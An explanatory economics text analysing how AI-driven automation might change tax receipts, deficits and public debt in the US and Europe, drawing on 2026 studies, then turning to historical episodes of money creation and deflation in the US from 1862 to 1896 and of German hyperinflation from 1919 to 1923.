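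When a firm replaces staff with software and keeps the savings as profit, it pays more corporate tax. Payroll and income tax receipts usually fall by more, so total revenue drops.

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated a tax rate of 15 percent on the profits AI might bring. For new investments that earn just enough to cover the cost of funding them, they used 10 percent, a rough average of CBO's estimates of about 6 percent for equipment and 21 percent for buildings. Returns on existing assets and exceptionally high profits are taxed at a total of 28 percent, because the company pays 21 percent and the shareholder later pays an effective 9 percent on what remains. They assumed that half of AI's profits would be taxed at each rate, which gave an average of 19 percent, and cut this to 15 percent to allow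 for evasion.

They compared this with the average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent that the richest fifth of households pay on all their income. The table applies these rates to $100 billion that these households would otherwise have received in the usual mixture of pay and profits, but now receive entirely as profit.

| What the $100 billion becomes | Tax rate | Tax collected | Change in revenue |
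|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on new investment with ordinary returns | 10% | $10.0 billion | −$15.9 billion |
| The mixture Dynan and colleagues used, after evasion | 15% | $15.0 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Profit on existing assets, or exceptional profit | 28% | $28.1 billion | +$2.2 billion |

In the middle row, a shift of 5 percent of GDP would cost the government a little over half a percent of GDP a year, which is small next to a deficit of nearly 6 percent.

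In the last row, a few AI companies earn monopoly profits and pay the full corporate rate on them, so the shift costs the treasury nothing and may even bring in a little more. The loss also depends on whose wages disappear. The average household pays 20.6 percent, so moving $100 billion of such households' income to profits would cost $5.6 billion, about half as much. Dynan and colleagues note that if the displaced workers are mostly low-paid, their income tax rate may be no higher than the rate on capital. An AI that replaces lawyers and programmers would therefore reduce tax receipts more, per dollar of lost pay, than one that replaces call-centre staff.

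### American forecasts of debt and deficits

The same paper has the longest horizon of the American models, at thirty years. Its scenarios add to the growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and machinery), which CBO expects to be 1.1 percent a year outside farming and government. The figures in the debt column compare with 175 percent of GDP in CBO's baseline.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years, share of GDP |
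|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 136% |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth, as pay and profits | 126% |
| Jobs disappear and new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth, as pay and profits | 126% |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Richest fifth, as profits only | 126% |
| Capital wins, but labour shares the gains | 1 point | 6% | Richest fifth, as pay and profits | 81% |

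When everyone gains, GDP ends up 16 percent larger than in the baseline and the debt 39 points lower. Higher tax revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 of those points. Another 7 come from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on the existing debt. The remaining 30 come from spending growing more slowly than the economy. Social Security raises retirees' benefits in line with prices, so pensioners fall behind workers when wages grow faster than prices. The spending Congress votes on each year, such as defence, roads and research, would fall from 6.1 percent of GDP to 4.5 percent.

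The three economists doubt that voters would let this happen. Most federal spending outside the big pension and health programmes has not trended down relative to GDP for decades, and neither has revenue. If Congress kept spending at its old share of a larger economy, only about 9 of the 39 points would be left.

Rising inequality reduces the debt by a further 49 points because the income tax takes a larger share from high earners. Dynan and colleagues taxed the extra income at the richest fifth's rate of 25.9 percent instead of the 20.6 percent average. Public finances improve even though four-fifths of households gain nothing.

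In the capital-wins scenario, GDP is 35 percent larger after thirty years, but the debt is 49 points lower, the same reduction as with half the extra growth. The low 15 percent tax rate on profits cancels the benefit of the additional growth. If the income had come as a mixture of pay and profits, the debt would have been 94 points lower, and smaller than it is today.

Some of the assumptions make the results look better. The model assumes that extra effort from others or extra machines will replace the work of people who lose their jobs, so output doesn't fall. It leaves out most of the added cost of benefits for the jobless. It also leaves out a risk the economists raise, that rich owners save so much of their income that total demand falls short. The assumed interest rates could be too high or too low. The estimates have them rising by about as much as productivity growth, and if they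 didn't change, debt in the everyone-gains case would be a further 12 points lower.

The Brookings Institution's model covers only ten years but allows for more ways in which AI could cost money. An earlier version, *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2024), focused on health care, life expectancy and productivity. Its estimates for 2044 ranged from a deficit larger by 1 percent of GDP to one smaller by 1.5 percent of GDP. The new version, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026), is more optimistic about growth. It finds that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity would cut the annual deficit from about 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent by 2036. In further simulations, where AI disrupts the labour market, improves health, or does both, effects specific to AI could reverse more than half of that improvement.

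*AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) gives figures for several of these offsets. Longer lives would add up to 3 million people of retirement age who draw pensions and Medicare. About 6 million fewer people would work, reducing tax receipts and increasing claims for food aid and disability benefits. Higher interest rates would add about $60 billion to the cost of the debt in 2036, and an international AI arms race could add more than $350 billion to defence spending over the decade. Income would also move from wages to profits.

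More than half of $2.2 trillion is over $1.1 trillion a year. Interest and defence account for perhaps a tenth of that, so most of the loss must come from pensioners, displaced workers and the weaker tax base. If the deficit fell only halfway to 2 percent of GDP, it would still be above 4 percent. CRFB estimates that the debt ratio would stop rising at a deficit of about 3 percent.

A third American group, the Budget Lab at Yale, based its estimate on a survey of what economists and technologists expect. It assumed productivity growth of 2.5 percent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 percent over the last decade. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that, with full employment, the debt would be 100.3 percent of GDP in 2035, compared with 118 percent in the Lab's baseline. If many people left the labour force and each received $5,500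 a year, roughly what the unemployed get now, the debt would be 108 percent of GDP. If they each received about $42,000, the average value of a retiree's benefits, it would be 112 percent.

*AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026) concludes that the debt would stop rising only if Washington didn't support displaced workers, but in its figures the job losses themselves add more to the debt than the support does. Raising support by about $36,500 a person adds 4 points to the debt ratio. At that rate, the first $5,500 adds only about 0.6 points, so the other roughly 7 points of the increase from 100 to 108 come from lost work and lost taxes.

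In July the Lab estimated the effect on revenue alone. If GDP grew by 3.3 percent a year and the labour share fell, federal revenue would be $216 billion higher in 2030, about a tenth of that year's projected deficit of $2.2 trillion (Axios gives both figures). Four years of growth at that rate, rather than the 1.8 percent that CBO expects, would make the economy about 6 percent, or some $2.2 trillion, larger. The treasury would then collect roughly 10 cents of each extra dollar of GDP, compared with more than 17 cents of the average dollar now. This estimate of the extra GDP is crude, but the ratio fits the 15 percent that Dynan and colleagues reached by a different method.

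### Why the European estimate points the other way

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, found that automation would make European deficits worse. Their starting point is an identity for the primary deficit, with every item measured as a share of value added, which is close to GDP:

deficit = public services − (labour tax rate × labour share) − (capital tax rate × capital share) − (consumption tax rate × private consumption) − other items

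The labour share is the part of national income paid for work. If a country taxed labour at 40 percent and capital at 20 percent, a fall of 5 percentage points in the labour share would reduce its revenue by 1 percent of value added. It would then have to cut public services by about that much, relative to the economy, to keep the deficit unchanged.

Spending on schools and hospitals is hard to cut because of Baumol's cost disease. Both employ many people, and when rising productivity pushes up wages elsewhere, they must pay more to keep them. Their costs therefore rise faster than other costs, even if teaching and nursing have not changed.

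The model has a market sector and a public sector, and AI widens the range of tasks that machines can do in each. In the main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the market sector and 2.5 percent in public services, and each automated task becomes 20 percent cheaper. When the model is calibrated to the 27 countries of the European Union, this raises output by 12 percent. If the public sector provides as many services as households want at the new costs, the deficit grows by nearly 1 percent of value added. Baumol's effect accounts for less than 0.1 percentage points of that increase. Nearly all of it comes from lost taxes on labour, which are not offset because spending on services keeps pace with the economy.

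With the amount of services held fixed, the result reverses. Output grows by 14 percent, the share of public services falls by about 2 points, and the deficit shrinks by 1.5 points. European governments could expand services by up to 7.3 percent without worsening their deficits, but households would want an 11.3 percent expansion.

The American and European results are therefore more similar than they look. Dynan and colleagues get most of their budget improvement from public spending that grows more slowly than GDP, as do Bastani and colleagues when they hold services fixed. In both models, rising receipts improve the budget only a little if spending grows with the economy. The level of spending is a political choice, and European voters who can afford more consumer goods may well ask for shorter hospital queues too.

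Differences between countries come mostly from the gap between taxes on labour and on capital. The deficit grows more than three times as much in Slovakia and Greece as in Luxembourg and the Netherlands. If foreigners supply the extra machines, the deficit worsens even with services fixed, because the profits leave the country and escape its consumption tax, and also its capital tax where countries tax people by residence. A country that mostly rents its AI from American companies should expect something like this.

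The main estimates for Europe assume that cash benefits grow with GDP. If governments instead tied them to prices or wages, which grow more slowly in the model, their share of GDP would fall by more than enough to cover the increase in the deficit. The model has no unemployment, however, so it can't show how many more people would need benefits.

### What the models assume about prices

None of these results comes from a scenario of falling prices. Dynan and colleagues build on CBO's projections, in which inflation on the Fed's preferred measure slows from 2.7 percent in 2026 to 2 percent by the end of the decade, and they don't vary that path. Harris and colleagues list channels that include higher GDP and higher interest rates but not a lower price level. The Yale scenarios reported in the press differ in productivity, employment and support for workers. Bastani and colleagues measure everything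 in units of the private good, so their model has relative prices but no general price level or money.

Deflation would weaken the largest source of improvement in the American model. If real growth is 2.2 percent a year and inflation is 2 percent, nominal GDP grows by about 4.2 percent while existing pensioners' cheques rise by about 2 percent, so their pensions shrink relative to GDP by roughly 2 percent a year. If prices instead fall by 2 percent a year, nominal GDP grows by about 0.2 percent and the cheques stay the same, because US law raises Social Security benefits when consumer prices rise but doesn't cut them when prices fall. Pensions then barely shrink relative to GDP, which removes almost all of the decline in spending that lowered the debt.

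Falling prices would also reduce revenue from the capital gains tax. An investor who buys an asset for $1,000 and holds it for ten years while its price rises with inflation of 2 percent a year sells it for $1,219. At the top rate of 23.8 percent, the investor owes $52 on the $219 gain, despite being no richer in real terms. If prices fell by 2 percent a year, the same asset would sell for $817. The investor would owe nothing and could set the $183 loss against other gains. The government would lose this revenue from inflation just as more of the nation's income took the form of capital gains.

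Existing debt is the largest item, since a swing from 2 percent inflation to 2 percent deflation at first adds about 4 points a year to the debt ratio. The everyone-gains scenario improves the ratio by 39 points over thirty years, or 1.3 points a year. A few years of unexpected deflation could therefore cancel a decade of that improvement, unless output grew much faster than these economists assume. Optimists like Musk do assume much faster growth, and if output grew by 10 percent a year, spending would again lag behind it even if prices fell.

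### What the United States has actually collected

US corporate tax receipts have fallen during the AI boom, from $530 billion (1.8 percent of GDP) in fiscal 2024 to $452 billion (1.5 percent) in fiscal 2025, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). Part of the drop occurred because the tax authority had let some companies in disaster areas postpone payments, which moved about $35 billion into fiscal 2024. Without that shift, receipts would have fallen by $43 billion. The other cause was the July 2025 tax and spending law, the "reconciliation act", which allowed companies to deduct more of certain investments immediately.

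Corporate receipts continued to decline in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, when they were $86 billion, or 24 percent, lower than a year earlier, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Profits were rising quickly at the time, at least at large listed companies.

Corporate tax receipts can lag behind profits when companies deduct their investment immediately. If a company spends $10 billion on servers and has to spread the deduction over five years, it saves $420 million in tax each year. If it can deduct everything at once, it saves $2.1 billion in the first year and nothing afterwards. The total is the same, but the government receives its money later. If the company then spends $20 billion the next year, its deduction is again larger than the slower rule would have allowed. Receipts therefore stay low for as long as investment keeps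 growing, and recover once it levels off. Warsh estimates that AI accounts for more than half of the recent growth in business investment, so the boom has probably reduced corporate tax receipts so far. The amount is uncertain because the official figures don't separate AI from other investment.

Total receipts in fiscal 2026 missed CBO's forecast because of tariffs. The Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs President Trump had imposed in 2025, and the government had to refund $145 billion to importers. The table compares the February forecast with the results in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026).

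| Fiscal 2026 | CBO forecast, February | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts | $5.60 trillion | $5.40 trillion |
| of which customs duties | $418 billion | about $173 billion |
| Spending | $7.45 trillion | $7.40 trillion |
| Deficit | $1.85 trillion | $1.99 trillion |

Total receipts fell about $196 billion short of the forecast. Customs duties alone fell $245 billion short, so all other revenue together beat the forecast by about $50 billion. Taxes on incomes and wages more than made up for weak corporate receipts in the first nine months. AI hasn't yet reduced what the government collects from pay, whatever its effect on individual workers.

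In October 2026, revenue was $36 billion lower than a year earlier and spending was $89 billion higher, leaving a deficit of $409 billion for the month (Rainey, 2026, *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year*). About $30 billion of the increase came from payments shifted by weekends and holidays. The gross national debt, which includes what the government owes to its own trust funds, has passed $40 trillion.

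### Whether the tax base will hold

There is a reasonable case that taxes on work will keep funding most of the budget. CBO expects wages and salaries to stay at 42 percent of GDP until 2036 and corporate profits to fall to 10 percent. That forecast includes only a small effect from AI, but larger effects needn't push labour out of the economy. Dynan and colleagues cite Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who argue that the capital share might settle well below 100 percent even if machines did nearly everything. When most goods become cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on the few things that still need human labour, which supports the pay of the people who provide them.

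The effect on budgets also depends on how AI is used. In the European model, wages rise even as the labour share falls, provided investors can add as many machines as they like at a constant cost. AI that makes employees more productive without replacing them would ease the pressure on budgets if public services gained more from it than private firms.

The technology boom of the 1990s is the most encouraging precedent. Bove describes earlier Brookings research which found that the boom raised annual tax revenue by about 2.2 percent of GDP, mostly through capital gains. Productivity growth ran about a percentage point above its long-run trend from 1995 to 2005, according to a column in Reason (2026), the same increase that the capital-wins scenario assumes. But the fiscal gains disappeared within a decade, once share prices had fallen. If a government relied on capital gains taxes to replace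 payroll taxes, its revenue would rise and fall with the stock market while its pension bill stayed the same.

In the American models, a larger AI boom improves the budget compared with no boom, even if profits are taxed lightly. The debt still rises from today's level in most scenarios, though more slowly than CBO expects. A shrinking tax base wouldn't by itself force the government to print money. The budget would come under more strain if employment fell sharply while prices were falling, because receipts would drop at once but pension and interest payments wouldn't.

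### Taxing profits or consumption instead

A government in that position could change its taxes before turning to the central bank. In the capital-wins scenario, taxing the new profits at 25.9 percent instead of 15 would leave the debt 45 points of GDP lower after thirty years, or 1.5 points a year on average, including the interest saved. Issuing new banknotes would raise about a third of a point of GDP a year at 2026's rate of growth.

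That estimate is on the high side. Dynan and colleagues accept that a higher tax would reduce saving and investment, and that capital can move to countries that tax it less. How much capital would leave depends on how the tax is designed. One proposal they describe, by the law professor Zachary Liscow, keeps the existing taxes but raises the corporate and top income tax rates and ends the rule that lets heirs escape tax on gains made before they inherited. Others want to tax wealth directly. Supporters of a Californian tax on billionaires estimate that billionaires pay only 0.2 percent of their wealth a year in state income tax. A tax on computing power would target AI companies, but it would raise the cost of the technology that is expected to make everyone richer.

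The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood go further, predicting that AI will push the capital share close to 100 percent and that governments will then rely more and more on consumption taxes, using the proceeds to fund a universal basic income. A consumption tax collects the same amount from a dollar of spending whether the money came from wages, dividends or a share sale. It also taxes existing fortunes when their owners spend them, and does less to discourage new investment. A value-added tax, which firms collect at each stage of production, could exempt a basic amount of spending so that most of the burden fell on the wealthy.

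Household spending is about two-thirds of US GDP, so a tax of roughly 4 percent on all of it would cover the primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, which would require a tax of about 24 percent, or more if some spending were exempt. The net cost would be smaller, as Widerquist estimates. A new consumption tax would also raise shop prices once, by up to its own rate. This would offset a year or two of deflation in the price index, but it wouldn't raise the incomes people use to repay their debts.

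Public ownership is another way for governments to collect some of the profits. A government that holds shares in AI companies receives dividends even if the companies find ways to reduce their tax bills. It could borrow to buy the shares, which would expose taxpayers to a fall in the stock market, or ask companies to pay some of their tax in shares. It would then have to decide whether to use its votes as a shareholder, and Dynan and colleagues worry that a fund set up as a passive investor might not stay passive.

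Any of these would need a majority in Congress, which will be harder to win the longer Congress waits. If AI concentrates income among the owners of capital, they will have more money to spend on opposing the taxes. Dynan and colleagues therefore suggest that Congress could pass rules in advance that take effect automatically. For example, the government could start buying shares once the capital share of income exceeds a set level.

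## The United States, 1862 to 1896: paper money in war, then thirty years of falling prices

In the winter of 1861, eight months into the Civil War, the American government had to choose between taxing, borrowing and creating money. The country had no central bank, so the Treasury issued the new money itself. For thirty years after the war, output grew quickly while prices fell, and Congress argued repeatedly about whether to issue more money.

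### Why the Union printed money

The federal government entered the Civil War short of revenue because it depended on import duties, which hadn't recovered from a slump in 1857, and the rebel Confederacy was now collecting the duties in southern ports. Congress authorised $250 million of borrowing in the summer of 1861. Hall and Sargent (2020), in *Debt and Taxes in Eight U.S. Wars and Two Insurrections*, describe how quickly that plan failed. After military defeats, Treasury Secretary Salmon Chase asked for another $200 million in December, and investors lost confidence. Banks were reluctant to buy more bonds at face value, and the Treasury refused to sell them for less. By 30 December the banks in New York, Boston and Philadelphia had stopped exchanging their notes for gold, and the government soon did the same.

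In February 1862 Congress authorised $150 million of paper notes, called greenbacks after their colour, which holders could not exchange for gold at the Treasury. Creditors had to accept them, but importers still paid duties in gold and the Treasury still paid bond interest in gold. Congress later raised the limit to $450 million, of which the Treasury issued about $430 million.

Lenders were still willing to lend, but not at the price the Treasury was willing to pay. Rockoff (2015), in *War and Inflation in the United States*, finds the same pattern in each of the country's major wars. The government printed money when more borrowing would have pushed interest rates above their pre-war level, partly because voters hated to see lenders profit from a war. The 1862 law also authorised $500 million of 6 percent bonds and let people exchange greenbacks for them at face value. Until Congress ended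 that right, people were buying the Treasury's bonds with money the Treasury had created.

Rockoff's figures show what happened next:

| Year | Money stock, millions of dollars | Cost of living (1860 = 100) | Interest rate on long-term federal bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 554 | 100 | 5.57% |
| 1861 | 558 | 106 | 6.45% |
| 1862 | 729 | 121 | 4.92% |
| 1863 | 973 | 151 | 4.37% |
| 1864 | 1,397 | 189 | 4.83% |
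| 1865 | 1,445 | 196 | 5.54% |

The printing was meant to lower interest rates, and they fell by about 2 percentage points in two years. But the cost of living rose by 25 percent in 1863 alone. Greenbacks were only part of the new money. From 1863 private banks could also issue notes backed by federal bonds, which gave them a reason to buy the bonds.

The public could follow the greenback's fall daily because gold dollars still traded on an open market. Jay Cooke, the banker who sold the government's bonds to ordinary households, advertised a return of about 8 percent "at the present premium on gold". A bond that cost 100 dollars in greenbacks paid 6 dollars a year in gold, so a gold dollar must then have been worth about 1.33 greenbacks. In July 1864, when the greenback was at its lowest, a gold dollar cost more than 2.5 greenbacks. Union soldiers' pay rose from 13 to 16 dollars a month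 in May 1864, but at that year's prices 16 dollars bought only what 8.50 had bought in 1860.

Hall and Sargent estimate that the war cost the Union 33 percent of one year's GDP. New money paid for about 20 percent of that, interest-bearing debt for 60 percent and higher taxes for 7 percent. Inflation, which reduced the real value of the debt, covered most of the rest. Martorelli (2014), in *Financing the Civil War*, gives the more conventional shares of 13 percent from printing, 66 from borrowing and 21 from taxes. The tax figures differ mainly because Hall and Sargent count only the increase over pre-war revenue. According to Martorelli, the Confederacy, which had little access to taxes, paid for 56 percent of its war costs by printing money. Its inflation was far worse than the Union's.

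### How the government paid its debts while prices fell

The federal debt grew from about $65 million in 1860 to about $2.7 billion in 1865. Over the next fifteen years prices fell by 2.7 percent a year on average, or by about a third in total. Hall and Sargent break down what this did to the debt held by private investors, which went from 22.1 percent of GDP to 15.6 percent:

| Cause of the change, 1865 to 1880 | Effect on debt ratio, points of GDP |
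|---|---|
| Returns paid to bondholders | +21.4 |
| Falling prices | +13.5 |
| Retiring paper money | +1.2 |
| Growth in real output | −14.5 |
| Budget surpluses before interest | −29.5 |
| Other | +1.4 |
| Total | −6.5 |

Economic growth did little more than offset falling prices, so the debt ratio would not have fallen without budget surpluses. In the ten years after the war, federal revenue averaged 4.7 percent of GDP, while spending other than interest averaged 2.5 percent. Congress had kept high import duties and the wartime taxes on alcohol and tobacco. The Treasury therefore had no deficit to cover with new money.

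The deflation was partly deliberate. The government wanted to exchange greenbacks for gold at the pre-war rate, which required prices in greenbacks to fall. Bondholders had lost about 6 percent a year in real terms during the war and earned 8.5 percent a year after it, so a hundred dollars invested in 1865 had more than tripled in purchasing power by 1880. Hall and Sargent see this as part of a bargain that American governments offered lenders until the Second World War, in which deflation would follow wartime inflation. The greenbacks were a borderline case of monetisation, because the government meant to withdraw at least some of them after the war.

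The Treasury withdrew few of the notes. In December 1865 the House of Representatives voted 144 to 6 in favour of shrinking the currency, but in February 1868 Congress stopped the reduction at $356 million. The economy then had to grow to match the existing supply of notes. The British weekly The Spectator explained in April 1874 that if Congress left the currency alone, "the increase of population and business" would bring it up to the value of gold.

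### Who wanted more money

Bondholders and debtors had opposite interests in this policy. The law of 1862 promised interest in gold but didn't specify whether the Treasury would repay the principal in gold or in greenbacks, which it could print. Congress settled the matter in March 1869, shortly after Ulysses Grant became president, by pledging to repay in coin. Cooke's sales campaign had helped bring about the pledge by spreading the bonds among many voters.

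The pressure to print returned after a financial panic in 1873. The Treasury reissued $26 million of the $44 million in greenbacks that it had withdrawn and kept as a reserve. President Grant considered this reserve proper for emergencies in which revenue suddenly fell below spending, so even a government with large surpluses issued paper money to cover a short gap. In April 1874 Congress passed an "inflation bill", which would have added up to $100 million to the paper currency, about a quarter of the greenbacks then in circulation. According to an account published with extracts from *Harper's Weekly*, its sponsors included senators from Indiana, Illinois, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and it was meant to help failing western farmers and manufacturers. New York's Union League Club petitioned against it.

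Most people expected Grant to sign the bill, but he vetoed it. His *Veto Message on Monetary Legislation* says the bill departed from the government's promises to its creditors and from his own. He predicted that its supporters would demand more if the first $100 million failed to bring relief. But he had also worried about debtors, warning in 1869 that an immediate return to gold would bring "bankruptcy and ruin to thousands" because people who had borrowed in cheap greenbacks would have to repay in more valuable ones.

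In January 1875 Grant signed the Resumption Act, which required the Treasury to exchange greenbacks for gold from 1 January 1879. In his *Message Approving Specie Resumption Act*, he asked Congress for more tax revenue to make the promise credible. The Treasury collected import duties in gold. It was taking in more gold than it paid out, and it sold some every month to cover its expenses in paper money. By 1879 a paper dollar was "as good as gold" (Hall and Sargent 2013, *Fiscal Discriminations in Three Wars*).

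The supply of greenbacks could now grow only as fast as the Treasury's ability to redeem them, so people who wanted more money in circulation turned to silver. The Bland-Allison Act of 1878, which Congress passed over President Rutherford Hayes's veto, required the Treasury to buy silver every month and coin it into dollars. The Sherman Silver Purchase Act of 1890 increased the purchases and had the Treasury pay for them with new notes. Neither law financed a deficit, because the new money paid for silver that mostly sat in government vaults.

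The 1890 law put the gold reserve at risk, because people could present the new notes at the Treasury and ask for gold, and every purchase of silver added to those claims. Doubts about whether the gold would last helped cause the panic of 1893, and Congress repealed the purchase requirement that year. In March 1894 President Grover Cleveland, a Democrat, vetoed a bill to coin the silver the Treasury already held. According to Ann Arbor District Library's *The Bill Vetoed*, a newspaper summary of his message, he credited the repeal with "a wholesome improvement" and feared a relapse.

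William Jennings Bryan won the Democratic nomination for president in 1896 by opposing this policy. He wanted the government to coin all the silver anyone brought to it, at a rate of 16 ounces of silver to 1 of gold. Silver was worth about half that on the market, so mine owners would have brought in large amounts, and the additional dollars would have raised prices and made debts easier to repay. He carried the South and much of the West but lost to the Republican William McKinley, who won the industrial states. Prices began to rise around the same time anyway, because gold discoveries, especially in South Africa, increased the supply of money without any new law.

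Presidents of both parties vetoed legislation to create new money, and bondholders and eastern financiers supported the vetoes. The Treasury never sided with debtors, since it could pay its own bills without inflation.

### Whether falling prices harmed the economy

Economists call a deflation "good" when new technology or cheaper materials make supply grow faster than demand, so prices fall while output and real incomes rise. They call it "bad" when spending shrinks and firms sell less even at lower prices, as in the Great Depression of the 1930s. The late nineteenth century looks like the good kind because output grew strongly, but slow growth in the supply of gold also held spending back.

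Bordo, Landon Lane and Redish (2004), in *Good versus Bad Deflation*, tried to separate these causes for the United States, Britain and Germany between 1880 and 1913. They used yearly data on prices, output and money to estimate unexpected changes, or "shocks", to the money supply, to the economy's capacity to produce, and to other parts of demand. Shocks to the money supply explained nearly all the movement in prices. Output depended mostly on productive capacity, although money had a noticeable effect on American output in several years. They concluded that the deflation was "primarily good", since the shortage of money that lowered prices did little damage to production.

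Their method provides weaker evidence that technology caused the deflation. To tell the shocks apart, they assumed that a change in supply could not affect prices permanently under the gold standard. On this theory, lower prices attract foreign buyers, who pay in gold, and the extra gold raises prices again. The assumption rules out in advance any lasting fall in prices caused by productivity shocks. The model also treats steady growth as background trend, so it can't attribute the effect of decades of gradual improvement in farms and factories to any shock. For the deflationary years alone, it had only 14 observations per country.

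The abstract of a later paper by the same three economists, *Deflation, Productivity Shocks and Gold*, reports both good and bad deflation in the United States, which complicates the earlier result. Bordo and Redish (2003) had already warned in *Is Deflation depressing?* that simply dividing deflation into good and bad doesn't fit the years before 1896, when a shortage of money and a rise in the supply of goods both lowered prices.

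Other researchers have tested only whether economies grew more slowly when prices were falling. Kehoe and Atkeson (2004), in *Deflation and Depression*, used more than a century of data from 17 countries and found virtually no link between deflation and depression outside the 1930s. Benhabib (2006), in *Moderate Inflation and the Deflation-Depression Link*, objected that very high inflation also goes with slow growth, which can hide a link between deflation and slow growth. After allowing for this, he found that growth tended to rise as inflation went from negative to moderate. Averages over all inflation rates may therefore make deflation look more harmless than it is.

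In *The costs of deflations*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements, Borio, Erdem and colleagues (2015) compared years of rising and falling prices in up to 38 economies. In the gold standard period, from 1870 to 1913, output per person grew by 1.5 percent a year when prices fell and by 1.6 percent when they rose. In the five years after the start of each lasting deflation, growth was 0.6 percentage points lower than in the five years before, a difference small enough to be chance. From 1929 to 1938, which included the Great Depression, output per person shrank by 0.8 percent a year when prices fell and grew by 3.5 percent when they rose. After the study accounted for falls in house and share prices, which often came at the same time, even the interwar deflations no longer had a statistically clear link with slower growth.

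### The objection about debtors

An economy can grow at a healthy average rate while deflation ruins people who owe fixed sums. If wheat had fallen in price by a third, like other prices, a farmer who borrowed in 1865 and repaid in 1880 had to sell 50 percent more wheat than would have covered the debt when he borrowed. His lender gained what he lost, so the loss might not appear in GDP.

Borio and colleagues found no sign that falling goods prices did more damage in countries with more debt, though they found signs of this for falling house prices. Their evidence is weak for the nineteenth century because their private debt figures for those years include only bank loans, and many farmers borrowed from insurance companies, merchants or private individuals. The economists call this part of their work exploratory.

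The harm also depends on whether borrowers expected prices to fall, because they could then have insisted on lower interest rates. Bordo and colleagues infer from the deflation's small effect on output that people had largely anticipated it, but then explain its unpopularity by suggesting that people had not. Lenders, at least, seem to have done better than they expected, since federal bondholders earned 8.5 percent, although part of that return compensated them for the risk that Congress would repay in paper.

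Farmers also believed that their crop prices fell faster than the prices of the manufactured goods they bought, according to NBER's *Good versus Bad Deflation* (2004). Workers objected to wage cuts. The paper cites a comparison from Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963). In the 1870s the money supply grew more slowly than output but faster than the workforce, so prices fell while wages in dollars rose. In the 1880s it grew more slowly than both, and employers cut wages. Prices fell even faster, so workers could buy more, but they didn't accept this as compensation for the cuts, and strikes and agitation over the currency increased.

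## Germany, 1919 to 1923: from war debt to hyperinflation

Germany ended the First World War with debt equal to nearly two years' national product. The United States had shrunk its Civil War debt by keeping wartime taxes and running budget surpluses, but Germany's new republican governments raised far too little in tax to do the same. They relied on short-term loans, and when lenders withdrew, the central bank (the Reichsbank) supplied the money instead. By November 1923, goods that had cost one mark in 1914 cost more than 700 billion marks.

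### War loans that fell short

Germany planned its war finances on the assumption that the war would be short. In August 1914 parliament ended the right to exchange banknotes for gold and let the Reichsbank lend to the government against treasury bills, which are promises to pay a fixed sum within a few months. The Reichsbank "discounted" these bills, meaning it bought them with new money for slightly less than their face value. About every six months the government sold long-term war loans to the public and used the proceeds to repay the bills.

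1914-1918-online's *War Finance and Monetary Consequences* traces how this arrangement failed. The first four loans, up to March 1916, raised more than enough to repay the bills, but the loans issued from September 1916 fell short. The number of subscriptions dropped from 7.1 million in March 1917 to 2.7 million in September 1918. Taxes and other regular income covered only 13 percent of the central government's wartime spending, and borrowing covered the rest.

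In December 1918 the central government owed 135 billion marks, of which 80 billion was in long-term loans. The rest was in short-term bills. Private investors held 28 billion of these, and the Reichsbank held the other 27 billion, or 49 percent. The privately held bills were dangerous because their owners could ask for cash within months. Total cash in circulation was 33 billion marks, so if these investors had all declined to renew and the Reichsbank had paid them off, cash in circulation would have grown by 85 percent.

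Price controls hid some of the wartime inflation. The money supply more than quadrupled between 1913 and 1918 while real output fell by about a quarter, but official wholesale prices only slightly more than doubled. People held money they couldn't spend, and prices rose sevenfold between December 1918 and March 1920.

### Why the republic didn't raise taxes

Post-war Germany would have needed taxes of about 35 percent of national income to cover its spending, compared with 15 percent before the war. It now had to support disabled soldiers, widows and orphans, pay interest on the war debt, and pay the reparations the Allies demanded. The president of the Reichsbank, Rudolf Havenstein, repeatedly urged the government to cut spending and raise taxes, but he kept discounting its bills.

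According to 1914-1918-online, weak governments under attack from the radical left and right could impose inflation more easily than taxes. Inflation also shrank the war debt and supported employment, and ministers hoped it might convince the Allies that Germany couldn't pay.

Reparations' share of the blame is less clear. Sargent (1982), in *The Ends of Four Big Inflations*, points out that without them the budget would have been close to balance in every year from 1920 to 1922. But some of the deficit was a bargaining position. James (2024), in *Hyperinflation after the First World War in Central Europe*, quotes Chancellor Wilhelm Cuno admitting privately in July 1923 that the government had wanted to settle reparations first and "clean up the tax problem afterward".

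For a time foreigners paid much of the cost. British and American investors bought marks, German securities and property because they expected the country to recover. By October 1921 Americans held 50 billion marks in notes, worth about $340 million at that month's exchange rate. As long as foreigners kept buying, the government could issue money without all of it being spent on goods in Germany. Wholesale prices fell by 23 percent between March 1920 and May 1921, so hyperinflation was not yet inevitable.

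### When the lenders left

On 24 June 1922 assassins killed the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau. James dates the end of foreign buying to that summer, when investors concluded that Germany was unlikely to pay its debts. The mark fell from 0.32 US cents in June to 0.03 in October.

The Treasury still had to repay maturing bills when private holders didn't renew them, so it sold new bills to the Reichsbank, which paid with new notes. The Reichsbank had become legally independent in May 1922, but Havenstein felt obliged to support the government, so fiscal dominance continued.

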